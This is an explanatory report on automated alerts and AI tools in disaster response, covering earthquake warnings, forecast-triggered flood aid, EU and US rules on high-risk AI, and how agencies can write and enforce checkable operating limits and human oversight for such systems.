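Google's earthquake alert system faced a fairer test on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart. According to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026), phones detected the first within three seconds, and the first warnings went out six seconds later. The system treated the overlapping waves as one large event. It sent 11.4 million alerts, nearly 1.4 million of them urgent, so it did not repeat its 2023 failure. Those totals don't show how many people in dangerous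 shaking got an urgent alert in time, the measure on which the system fell short in April 2025.

Simon writes that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people. The Next Web, writing in the week of the disaster, considered it too soon to know. Mousavi's most direct evidence is videos and comments on social media, but people who received no alert, or whose buildings collapsed on them, are unlikely to have posted any.

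### A false alert in Nevada

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) early warning system, made the opposite mistake on 4 December 2025, when it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported that people hundreds of miles away received phone alerts urging them to drop and hold on to something sturdy.

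*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the USGS's preliminary explanation. The processing software misread data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. Another had broken down, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such false signals, but the USGS says they were insufficient.

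Comparing several sensors is a good safeguard if they fail independently. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment. Three independent sensors would all be wrong one time in a billion. If all three depend on a communications link that fails one time in a thousand, they will all be wrong about that often. An agency that relies on automatic alerts should ask how many of the sensors that must agree share a cable, a power supply or a software update.

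The USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later, but the alerts had already gone out. A stop rule for such alerts mostly protects people from the next false one. Until someone repairs a faulty link, for example, the rule could exclude every station on it or require more stations to detect an earthquake before an alert goes out.

Six days after the false alert, members of Congress wrote to the USGS with questions about its criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Legislators can't oversee a threshold they learn about only after it has failed. Foreign governments are in a weaker position with Google, which sets its own thresholds and sends alerts in 98 countries, some of which have no other system. Harold Tobin, who directs the earthquake monitoring network of the US Pacific Northwest, told the BBC that openness about how well the system works is critical,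 and wondered whether some countries would leave alerts to Google. Google describes the system as a supplement to national ones. A government that relies on it anyway should at least obtain the thresholds and a record of the misses.

### Money released by a flood forecast

Humanitarian organisations use the term "anticipatory action" for aid they release before a predicted disaster. They agree beforehand on the trigger, who gets help, what kind of help they get, and where the money will come from. To set a trigger, they decide which forecast to use and for which place, how many days ahead to act, and how severe and how likely the predicted event must be. Acting earlier leaves more time to deliver the aid, but the forecast is less certain. They can then check old forecasts to see how often the trigger would have fired and how often a disaster followed.

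*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The pilot's two-step trigger used a single river gauge. The readiness step required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the flow would stay above 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, a level the river reaches about once in five years. The activation step required a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would pass 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

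When the readiness step was triggered on 4 July, the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, began phoning 40,000 poor households on existing aid lists to check who they were and whether they could receive money by phone. This step released no money. The activation step was triggered on 11 July, and the first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. More than half of the recipients got their money that day. In the last severe flood, in 2019, cash arrived 100 days after the peak.

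In all, 23,434 households received 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. Anticipation Hub reports that each payment was worth 53 US dollars and that the payments reached about 145,000 people.

Pople and colleagues could not randomise who got the money, so they compared households that received it with households on the same lists and in the same villages that did not. To save time, the World Food Programme had contracted only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile payment companies, bKash, and households missed out if they used a different company or their bKash account was inactive. The two groups were similar on the basic characteristics the researchers could check, apart from a small difference in schooling. The researchers had no data on income or wealth, so the households that got the money may have been somewhat better off to begin with.

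Three months later, children in households that got the cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a later survey of some of the households, those that got the cash were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved people and animals to safety, and they lost fewer assets.

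The main comparison is between cash and no cash, so it does not isolate the benefit of paying early. The evacuations are a reason to think timing mattered, because households cannot move livestock out of a flood's way a hundred days afterwards. The money may also have worked as a warning, since the callers had not told households that a flood was coming. Pople and colleagues included a claim about the benefit of acting one day earlier in the abstract of a 2024 draft, but it does not appear in the published abstract.

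The Bangladesh trigger used two conventional hydrological models, one global and one run by the country's own flood centre, and no machine learning. Mousavi likewise describes Google's earthquake detection as based on wave physics and the pattern of phones that respond, so both cases are better evidence about automatic action than about AI. A machine-learning flood forecast could feed the same kind of trigger, but the organisations involved would need to check how the model had performed in past floods on that river, and recheck the threshold whenever the developer updated the model.

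### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a fund covers 200 districts for one flood season, and severe floods strike 25 of them. The fund can release money when the forecast chance of a flood passes 80%, 50% or 20%.

| Invented example, 25 severe floods | Floods paid for in time | Missed floods (households bear the cost) | False alarms (the fund bears the cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at 80% | 9 | 16 | 1 |
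| Pay at 50% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Pay at 20% | 21 | 4 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% catches six more floods for four more false alarms, which is an easy choice. Lowering it to 20% catches another six but adds 14 false alarms. If each payout were as large as the one in Bangladesh, about 1.2 million dollars, those 14 would cost about 17 million. The money would still help very poor families, but if it emptied the fund, none would be left for people hit by the next flood.

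Where the forecast probabilities are reliable, the best threshold follows from how bad the two errors are. Let *H* be the harm that acting in time prevents, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the chance of the event. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The fund should pay when the forecast probability of a flood reaches 20% if a missed flood is four times as bad as a false alarm, or 50% if the two are equally bad. The 50% readiness step in Bangladesh therefore looks rather high, because a false alarm at that stage would have led to little more than a lot of phone calls. The organisations may have had good reasons, such as not wanting to put their partners on alert too often, but a fund should be able to state them.

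If an earthquake alert system misses a quake, the people in the buildings suffer the harm. A false alarm can also hurt someone who runs down the stairs, and too many will lead people to ignore the next alert. After the April 2025 earthquake, at least 359 people in Istanbul needed treatment, mostly for injuries from panic, although nobody knows how many were reacting to the alert rather than the shaking. Google's users seem to tolerate mild false alarms. Stogaitis reports that 79% of survey respondents who got an alert but felt nothing still found it very helpful. However, people who were annoyed enough to switch the alerts off would be missing from later surveys.

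Different actions can have different thresholds. The formula gives a low threshold for cheap, harmless actions and a high one for costly or dangerous ones. A quiet notification can go out on weaker evidence than an alarm that wakes a city, and phone calls can start on a less certain forecast than payments.

### Whether to keep a last human check

If a seismologist took a minute to review an earthquake alert before it went out, everyone within about 200 km would feel the shaking before the alert arrived, because the strong waves cover that distance in a minute. If the seismologist were asleep or on another call, nobody would get an alert. The best argument for such a review is the false alert in Nevada, where a seismologist with a minute to spare might well have noticed that the data from the five stations did not fit a real earthquake.

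A second machine is a more practical check than a person here. Mousavi and colleagues suggest combining phones with conventional seismometers. In April 2025, only two seismic stations were within 30 km of the epicentre, while 560 phones responded in the same area. Phones and seismometers are likely to fail for different reasons, so phone data might have contradicted the stations in Nevada within seconds, and seismometer data might have corrected the phones in Türkiye. However, requiring both to agree would cause more missed alerts, especially where stations or phones are sparse. An agency could let either one trigger the mild notification and require both for the urgent alert.

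The case for a human check is much stronger when a forecast triggers payments. In Bangladesh, three days passed between the activation step and the first payment, so someone could have spent an hour checking that the gauge wasn't broken. This would not have delayed the payments, because staff were still phoning households.

An hour's check could turn into a new negotiation. An official who may stop a payment for any reason can also stop it because the budget is tight or the district votes for the opposition, and the fund would again be paying after the flood. Officials should be able to stop a payment only for a few reasons written down beforehand, such as a faulty gauge or a forecast based on the wrong data. If the official checking the payment doesn't object by a set deadline, it should go out.

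## What laws and humanitarian standards require

The law may already settle some of an agency's choices about where to require human review. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules. US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, US counties have few rules specific to AI, and aid organisations mostly follow standards they wrote themselves.

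### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, and requires disclosure for some others. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances or sets their priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, a guide from the European Emergency Number Association, quotes the point in full. Agencies may still use all of these systems, under conditions.

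Call-sorting software remains in the high-risk class even when a dispatcher checks its output. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the class depends on a system's intended purpose.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It had been due to publish them by 2 February and took comments until 23 June, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the first of the three documents, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026).

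The European Commission's worked examples put three versions of similar wildfire software in three different classes. A program that models how a fire might spread is outside point 5(d) because it has no link to dispatch. A program that helps decide where to station firefighters in advance falls under point 5(d) but is exempt, because it only does preparatory work that analysts and a commander then evaluate. A program that triggers the dispatch, or clearly recommends how to allocate staff to contain the fire, is high-risk even if staff still make the decision.

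A supplier could therefore move a product from the first class to the third by adding a panel of suggested crews in a software update. The agency should recheck the classification whenever an update adds a feature.

The boundary is harder to find in call-taking, where the Commission's distinction depends on whether the software helps judge the call or only records it. Software that transcribes a panicking caller and picks out key words is outside point 5(d), but software that detects key words suggesting a medical emergency, and so helps the call-taker judge its severity, is high-risk. Screen layout can blur this distinction. For example, a transcript that prints "not breathing" in large red letters records the call but also, to some extent, helps the call-taker judge its severity.

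Point 5(d) does not cover general early warning, including flood mapping and seismic monitoring. A tool that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures is also exempt, as long as it presents facts without ranking anyone. By the same reasoning, software that marks roofs with people on them would probably be exempt unless it also ranked those roofs for rescue.

Disaster aid can fall under point 5(a), which covers AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public assistance. The Commission includes software that ranks applicants for social housing and software that only flags applications for a fraud check, since a flag can delay or stop a payment. Software that only translates applications is exempt. If a European authority used software like the system in Domfeh and Dancy's review, which matches displaced households to temporary housing, it would probably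 have to treat the software as high-risk.

### Whether the act requires a human in the loop

Article 14 of the act, on human oversight, is easy to misread as a ban on high-risk systems that act without a person's approval. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the basic requirement is that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

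- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each output. Only the article's last paragraph requires confirmation before action, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The legislators evidently knew how to require prior approval, but they did not do so for emergency calls. The references to autonomy and a stop button would also make little sense if every high-risk system needed a person's approval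 before acting.

A human on the loop can therefore be enough to satisfy Article 14. A system that sends an ambulance unless a dispatcher objects within thirty seconds could comply if a dispatcher is watching and has time to object. It would be hard to call the oversight effective if the system ran all night with nobody at the screen. If a mistake would cause harm before anyone could stop the system, approval in advance may be the only oversight that works. Article 14 may then require a human in the loop for that system, though it doesn't for high-risk systems in general.

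The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human decision. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An ambulance service that let software alone decide who waits would probably need to qualify for an exception.

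Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak. It requires providers to enable staff to remain aware of the bias, but a dispatcher who knows about it can still accept a wrong ranking at the end of a night shift. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency could meet its wording just by teaching staff about the bias.

### What the organisation using the system must do

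Under the act, an organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer. Deployers have their own duties, which are set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, so a fire service or call centre can't leave compliance to its supplier. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

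Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. A junior dispatcher who needs a supervisor's permission to reject the software's ranking can't oversee the software effectively, however well trained they are.

A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. Suspending it could be very hard in a disaster. A call centre that relies on software to sort thousands of calls in a night can't simply switch it off unless staff have another way to sort them and have practised it.

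Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them. It does not specify how, and a call-taker can hardly read out a notice to someone reporting a fire. A notice on the service's website might be enough, but that is a guess until the Commission or a court settles it.

Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The 2026 amendments let them refer to a data protection assessment they have already done.

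Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires providers to build systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

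Six months is a short time to keep logs after a disaster. Google's researchers took more than two years to publish what had gone wrong with the earthquake alerts in Türkiye, and a public inquiry could easily take as long. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require a log of what the dispatcher saw on the screen or why they overrode a recommendation. An agency that wants to audit its reviewers as well as its software should record both.

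### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not change Articles 12, 14 or 26.

A system already in service on the new date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A public call centre that installs sorting software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it for nearly three years without meeting any of the duties for high-risk systems. This would be unwise, because callers face the same risk before the deadline as after it.

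One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. For now, suppliers and agencies have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means in a call centre.

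Some lighter duties already apply. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) describes the disclosure rules in force since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots and automated phone lines must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Organisations must label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

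The act exempts text from the labelling rule if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A flood warning that a language model drafts and a mayor approves therefore probably needs no label. A chatbot that answers questions about shelters needs a notice, even though it falls outside the high-risk class.

### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. For most federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum labels AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, including emergency services, is high-impact.

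Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. They must test a system before deploying it, write an impact assessment, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by a decision a way to have a person review it, and seek feedback from users and the public. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by justifying the waiver in writing.

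The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which must publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. The "high-impact" label in such an inventory applies to a use rather than to a piece of software. FEMA planners could reasonably argue that using an image model to see which towns a hurricane had hit hardest was not high-impact, but they could hardly argue this if the model's damage scores determined which households got money.

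Many uses would fall between those two. An agency could claim that an inspector's visit was the principal basis for a decision and that the score was only a hint, even if the inspector had seen the score first. The EU's approach leaves less room for this argument because it depends on what the system is intended to do rather than how much weight someone gave its output.

M-25-21 does not bind states or counties, although they run most emergency call centres and order most evacuations. They are subject to any AI laws their state has passed and to older laws that apply whether or not they use software. For example, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits a county that takes federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, even when it uses a product it bought to rank its calls.

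A small county's best tool is probably the purchase contract. The county can copy the federal practices into it and require test results on local data, notice before updates and access to the logs. Suppliers may not offer these terms unless asked, since few claim to meet a recognised standard for governing AI.

### Aid organisations and the people they serve

Aid organisations often work where none of these rules apply or where nobody can enforce them. UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts. SAPEA lists legal and ethical gaps in humanitarian operations outside the EU among the problems for policymakers to address.

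The UN system adopted its own principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. The principles require human oversight, including the ability to override a system, and generally forbid leaving life-and-death decisions to AI. As written, they are stricter than Article 14, but they are internal policy, and a refugee who thinks an agency has broken them normally can't take the agency to court.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's Code of Conduct for disaster relief dates from 1994, so it does not mention AI. The movement and the many charities that have signed the code promise to involve people who receive aid in managing it, and to be accountable to them as well as to donors. These commitments are voluntary and apply naturally to software that helps choose who gets aid.

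McElhinney's *Community-in-the-loop* develops the same idea for AI. She directs the CDAC Network, which works to improve communication between aid organisations and people in crises. She objects to relying on a human in the loop because that human might be a technical adviser at headquarters, far from anyone who bears the consequences of a mistake. She wants affected people to help design, deploy and oversee the systems, including deciding what the AI must never do. She also wants them to know when AI materially influences a decision about them and to be able to have a person review it.

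Residents have knowledge that the software and staff lack. Before the Bangladesh flood pilot, a few residents could probably have named the neighbours who would miss out if the cash came through a single mobile payment company. Residents also have a better claim than a supplier to judge whether an elderly couple or a family with small children should come first when there isn't enough for both.

Residents can discuss the criteria before the flood season, just as aid funds set their triggers in advance, since nobody can hold a village meeting while the water is rising. Deciding who speaks for the community is a more serious problem than timing. A committee drawn from a village's most powerful families might approve criteria that leave out widows or recent arrivals, and the agency could then point to the committee's approval when those people complained. McElhinney gives no evidence that community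 oversight reduces errors or makes aid fairer, and she doesn't say who decides if residents and the agency disagree.

She also warns that aid organisations short of money may use AI to reanalyse earlier surveys instead of asking people again. The answers may describe a village as it was before half its residents fled, even though the process looks like consultation.

CDAC, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory have been developing a set of tools called the SAFE AI Framework, with early guidance from refugees in Kakuma camp in Kenya. McElhinney wants organisations to build on the feedback and complaint systems they already have, because few can afford separate ones for AI. An organisation could start by telling people when software helped select or reject them, and giving its complaints staff the authority to reverse the decision.

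| Regime | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of AI for sorting emergency calls, dispatch, emergency triage or public aid eligibility | Effective oversight by trained people with authority, logs kept for at least six months, reporting of incidents, informing affected people | From 2 December 2027, and by 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities |
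| EU AI Act, general rules | Providers of chatbots, publishers of AI-generated text and organisations whose staff use AI | Disclosure, labelling with an exception for reviewed text, and support for AI literacy | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that the EU's data protection law covers | No solely automated decisions with significant effects on people, unless an exception applies | In force |
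| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies, including FEMA | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, oversight, human review and feedback for high-impact AI | Issued April 2025, with one year to comply |
| US state and local rules | States, counties and sometimes their suppliers | Vary by state, while federal anti-discrimination law applies to recipients of federal money | Varies |
| UN principles on AI | UN organisations | Human oversight and, as a rule, no life-and-death decisions left to AI | Internal policy since 2022 |
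| Red Cross and Red Crescent Code of Conduct | The movement and charities that have signed | Involving recipients in managing aid and being accountable to them | Voluntary, since 1994 |
| CDAC's community-in-the-loop approach | Nobody | A role for affected people in design and oversight, a right to know and access to human review | Proposal |

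## Writing and enforcing an operational boundary

After deciding what a tool may do, an agency has to write the limits clearly enough for a tired supervisor to follow and, where possible, build them into the software. Makers of self-driving cars have worked on this problem for years, and disaster agencies can borrow much of their method.

### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Car makers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system should work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016. The conditions can include place, weather, time of day and road type. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a maker must show that the car drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer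 hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver or pulling over.

A rescue service has to keep operating when the software that ranks requests for help stops, because the requests keep coming. The agency therefore has to work out its safe state beforehand.

Other industries have adopted the idea. Europe's aviation regulator applies it to AI components in aircraft, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 specification for railways and recommends the approach for all AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues for applying it to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Because nobody can assess such a model for every possible task, she calls for a separate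 risk assessment for each intended use. Under this approach, a county's approval of a chatbot for summarising plans would not cover sorting rescue requests.

A system's operational design domain describes what its developers designed and tested it for. The agency's operational boundary should normally be narrower, but it also covers matters that a supplier can't settle, such as who may act on the output.

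A system can perform badly even inside its domain, because a model learns only an approximation of that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the domain from the part the model covers adequately. Suppose a county's software for ranking flood calls was trained on thousands of calls about houses but almost none about caravan parks. A call from a caravan park is within the domain, but the software may rank it badly.

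Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add a moral limit to the technical one. Their "moral operational design domain" covers only what people and AI both can and ought to do together. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used on nails. Ranking software could learn to put expensive houses first, but that would fall outside the domain because it ought not to. A county ought to help people who are too badly injured to phone, but ranking their needs also falls outside the domain because the software can't rank a request that nobody has sent.

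SAPEA recommends that agencies set their priorities and thresholds for action before a crisis, independently of any tool, and design the AI to work within them. It cites the trial after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as a warning of the legal risks when officials don't separate an uncertain forecast from the rule for acting on it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and many can't be expressed in numbers. An agency can turn some of them into technical rules, for instance by withholding property values from the ranking software. But an address reveals much the same thing, so the agency should also compare how the software ranks similar requests from rich and poor streets.

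### Wording that someone can check

"Human oversight will be maintained" is a poor rule because it leaves out who will check what, and by when. Two people could look at the same night's records and disagree about whether staff had followed it. A better rule would be "A dispatcher reads every rescue request within 15 minutes of arrival," because a reviewer could use the records to check whether this had happened.

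Vague wording is common in descriptions of real systems too. In *From Data to Decisions*, Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) describe a system of AI agents for disaster analysis in which human analysts "remain in the loop at critical stages", but they don't name the stages. This is a short conference abstract, so they may have defined the stages elsewhere. Still, an agency that copied the phrase into its own rules would have no specific requirement to enforce.

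Khlaaf gives a good model from driving. The general requirement is that a car should get into the correct lane for its turn. The matching safety requirement sets a limit that a tester can measure. It forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared.

The table applies the same approach to software that marks people on flooded roofs. The county and its numbers are invented.

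| Part of the boundary | Too vague | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and place | For use in flood emergencies | River floods in Marsh County, with the Mill Bridge gauge below 9.0 m |
| Accepted inputs | Good-quality images | Daylight pictures from the county's two drone models, taken from 50 to 120 m up and less than 30 minutes old |
| Permitted users | Trained staff | People on the duty list who have passed the image exercise in the past 12 months |
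| Permitted uses of the output | Supports decision-making | Sets the order in which staff look at pictures |
| Forbidden actions | Must not replace human judgment | Cannot send a boat, delete a picture or mark a street as searched |
| Confidence limit | Staff will review uncertain cases | Staff look at every picture with a score from 0.2 to 0.7 within ten minutes, and at 50 random lower-scoring pictures an hour |
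| Expiry time | Information should be current | Marks disappear from the map after 60 minutes |
| Fallback | Backup procedures are in place | Without power or a network, crews search from the printed street grid, which they practise every May |
| Owner | The agency is responsible | L. Kowalski, or D. Pruitt when Kowalski is off duty |

The confidence limit needs the most care, because a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026), a study of ambulance travel times, recommends checking a system's stated uncertainty in each setting where staff will use it. For example, software might give ranges of arrival times that are meant to be right 90% of the time. They could be right 95% of the time in town and only 60% of the time on flooded rural roads, and still average 90% if six in seven trips are in town.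 Dispatchers would then trust the ranges too much on the roads where delays are most likely. The 50 random pictures in the table are a safeguard against the related problem of wrong answers with high confidence scores.

Agencies may put off planning the fallback. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, a preprint that reviews 198 studies, find little stress-testing under uncertainty and inadequate design for failing safely or continuing to work after a fault. A fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the failure, so a backup plan kept on a shared drive is useless if a flood cuts the power.

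The owner should be a person rather than a department. Unclear roles lead to what *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) calls "authority confusion", in which nobody is sure whether a person or the AI has the final word. The paper synthesises other research and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the remedy takes little effort. Khlaaf similarly warns that calling someone a "human in the loop" can hide what that person is there to do, and she lists nine possible roles, including "warm body".

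### A boundary for ranking rescue requests

Rescue requests often lack the details a crew needs. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of six details appeared in each of 1,651 tweets that people had labelled as requests or urgent needs. The details were the location, the type of incident, any hazards, the access route, what people needed and how many needed it. No tweet gave more than four of the six, and only 18 gave four. About a quarter gave none.

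Molek and colleagues suggest forwarding only messages that contain a minimum number of details, so that responders don't have to read everything. Only 18 tweets had at least four details. The model that was best at finding them caught 16 but forwarded 97 tweets in all, so about one in six forwarded tweets was correct. This cut the reading by 94%. But even if it worked perfectly, a four-detail minimum would hold back the other 1,633 requests, and someone trapped in an attic may send only "help" and a street name. A count of details measures how ready a request is for a crew to act on, not how urgent it is.

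These results don't transfer directly to emergency calls. The tweet category includes appeals for money and supplies as well as rescue, and dispatchers can ask callers questions, whereas the tweets had to be judged as written. The "correct" counts also came from another language model, GPT-4o. One researcher had checked it on 60 tweets, and its answers matched his on 356 of 360. Still, a county should not let its software make someone wait because a detail is missing.

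Language models can also contradict themselves when they rank people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three models compare pairs of homeless households or emergency patients and combined the answers into a ranking. A model may put request A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No order fits all three answers, so each person's place depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradiction. Pokharel and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of consistency,

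*ζ* = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number).

Twenty requests can produce at most 330 circular triples, so 33 give a *ζ* of 0.9. Kendall's *τ* measures how closely the orders from two runs agree. If two runs disagree on 19 of the 190 pairs that 20 requests make, *τ* is (171 − 19) ÷ 190, or 0.8. A county needs both measures, because the Llama model was the most consistent within a run, while the Qwen model gave the most stable order between runs. Neither measure would detect that a model puts the same people last every time.

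The boundary below uses these findings, and an agency would have to replace the invented numbers with ones from its own tests.

| Marsh County dispatch centre | Rescue-request ranking model, version 3.2. Valid until 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Hazard and place | River floods within the county, with the Mill Bridge gauge below 9.0 m, the highest level in the test data. Not for dam failures or chemical spills. |
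| Accepted inputs | Call transcripts and text messages in English or Spanish, less than 10 minutes old, with a location in the county. All other requests go straight to a dispatcher. The model does not receive names, nationality or property values. |
| Permitted users | Dispatchers and supervisors on the duty list who have passed the flood exercise in the past 12 months. |
| Permitted use | A dispatcher reads every request within 15 minutes of its arrival. The model may bring that deadline forward. |
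| Forbidden actions | The model may not postpone a deadline, close or merge requests, contact callers, or send or recall crews. |
| Confidence limit | If the model's confidence is below 0.8, a dispatcher reads the request within 3 minutes. Each hour the supervisor also ranks 10 random requests without seeing the model's order. |
| Expiry | A rank lapses after 10 minutes, or at once if the caller sends new information. The reading deadline stays in force. |
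| Fallback | Without a network, the model runs on the centre's laptop. Without power, or if the model stops, dispatchers read requests in order of arrival and use the printed question card. They practise this every three months. |
| Activation | The shift supervisor starts the model for one shift of up to 12 hours. First it ranks 20 saved requests twice. It does not start if any of the 5 life-threatening ones falls outside the top 8, or if the two orders differ on more than 10 of the 190 pairs. |
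| Stop rule | M. Alvarez (days) or T. Boyle (nights) switches the model off if dispatchers find 2 life-threatening requests in its bottom half within an hour. Any dispatcher may also stop it. Only the owner may restart it. |
| Owner | L. Kowalski, operations chief. Deputy: D. Pruitt. One of them is on duty whenever the model runs. |
| Changes | The supervisor may tighten a limit at once. Loosening one needs the owner and the emergency manager, and lapses at the end of the shift. Nobody may lift a forbidden action during a flood. |

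In an ordinary queue, moving one request up moves others down, so a ban on moving requests down would be impossible to keep. A 15-minute deadline for each request allows the model to speed up one without making another wait past its limit.

The centre can meet the deadline only if it has enough dispatchers. If it takes two minutes to read a request, four dispatchers can read 120 an hour. A county that expects more than that should arrange for a neighbouring centre to help, or set a deadline it can meet.

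### Building the limits into the software

Staff under pressure will forget some of these rules, so the software should enforce as many as it can. The simplest safeguard is an input check that stops the model from running outside its limits. It can compare the gauge reading, the location, the language and the age of a message with the written limits. It can also check that the supplier hasn't changed the model version. A rejected request must appear on a dispatcher's screen immediately, because otherwise it would go unanswered.

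Fixed checks can miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, a gauge reading of 8.5 m and a power cut may each be within limits, although the model has never processed both together. A second AI system could look for unfamiliar inputs, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out detectors based on neural networks because they would need their own training, assurance and operational design domain. A small agency is probably better off with simple checks that its staff understand, together with the supervisor's random sample.

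Permissions limit what the software can do with its output. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point to geofencing, which keeps a drone within a set area, and flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft beyond its limits. Similarly, the ranking model can use an account that can read requests and bring a deadline forward but has no access to the functions that close a request or send a crew. A software fault or careless click then can't trigger those actions through that account.

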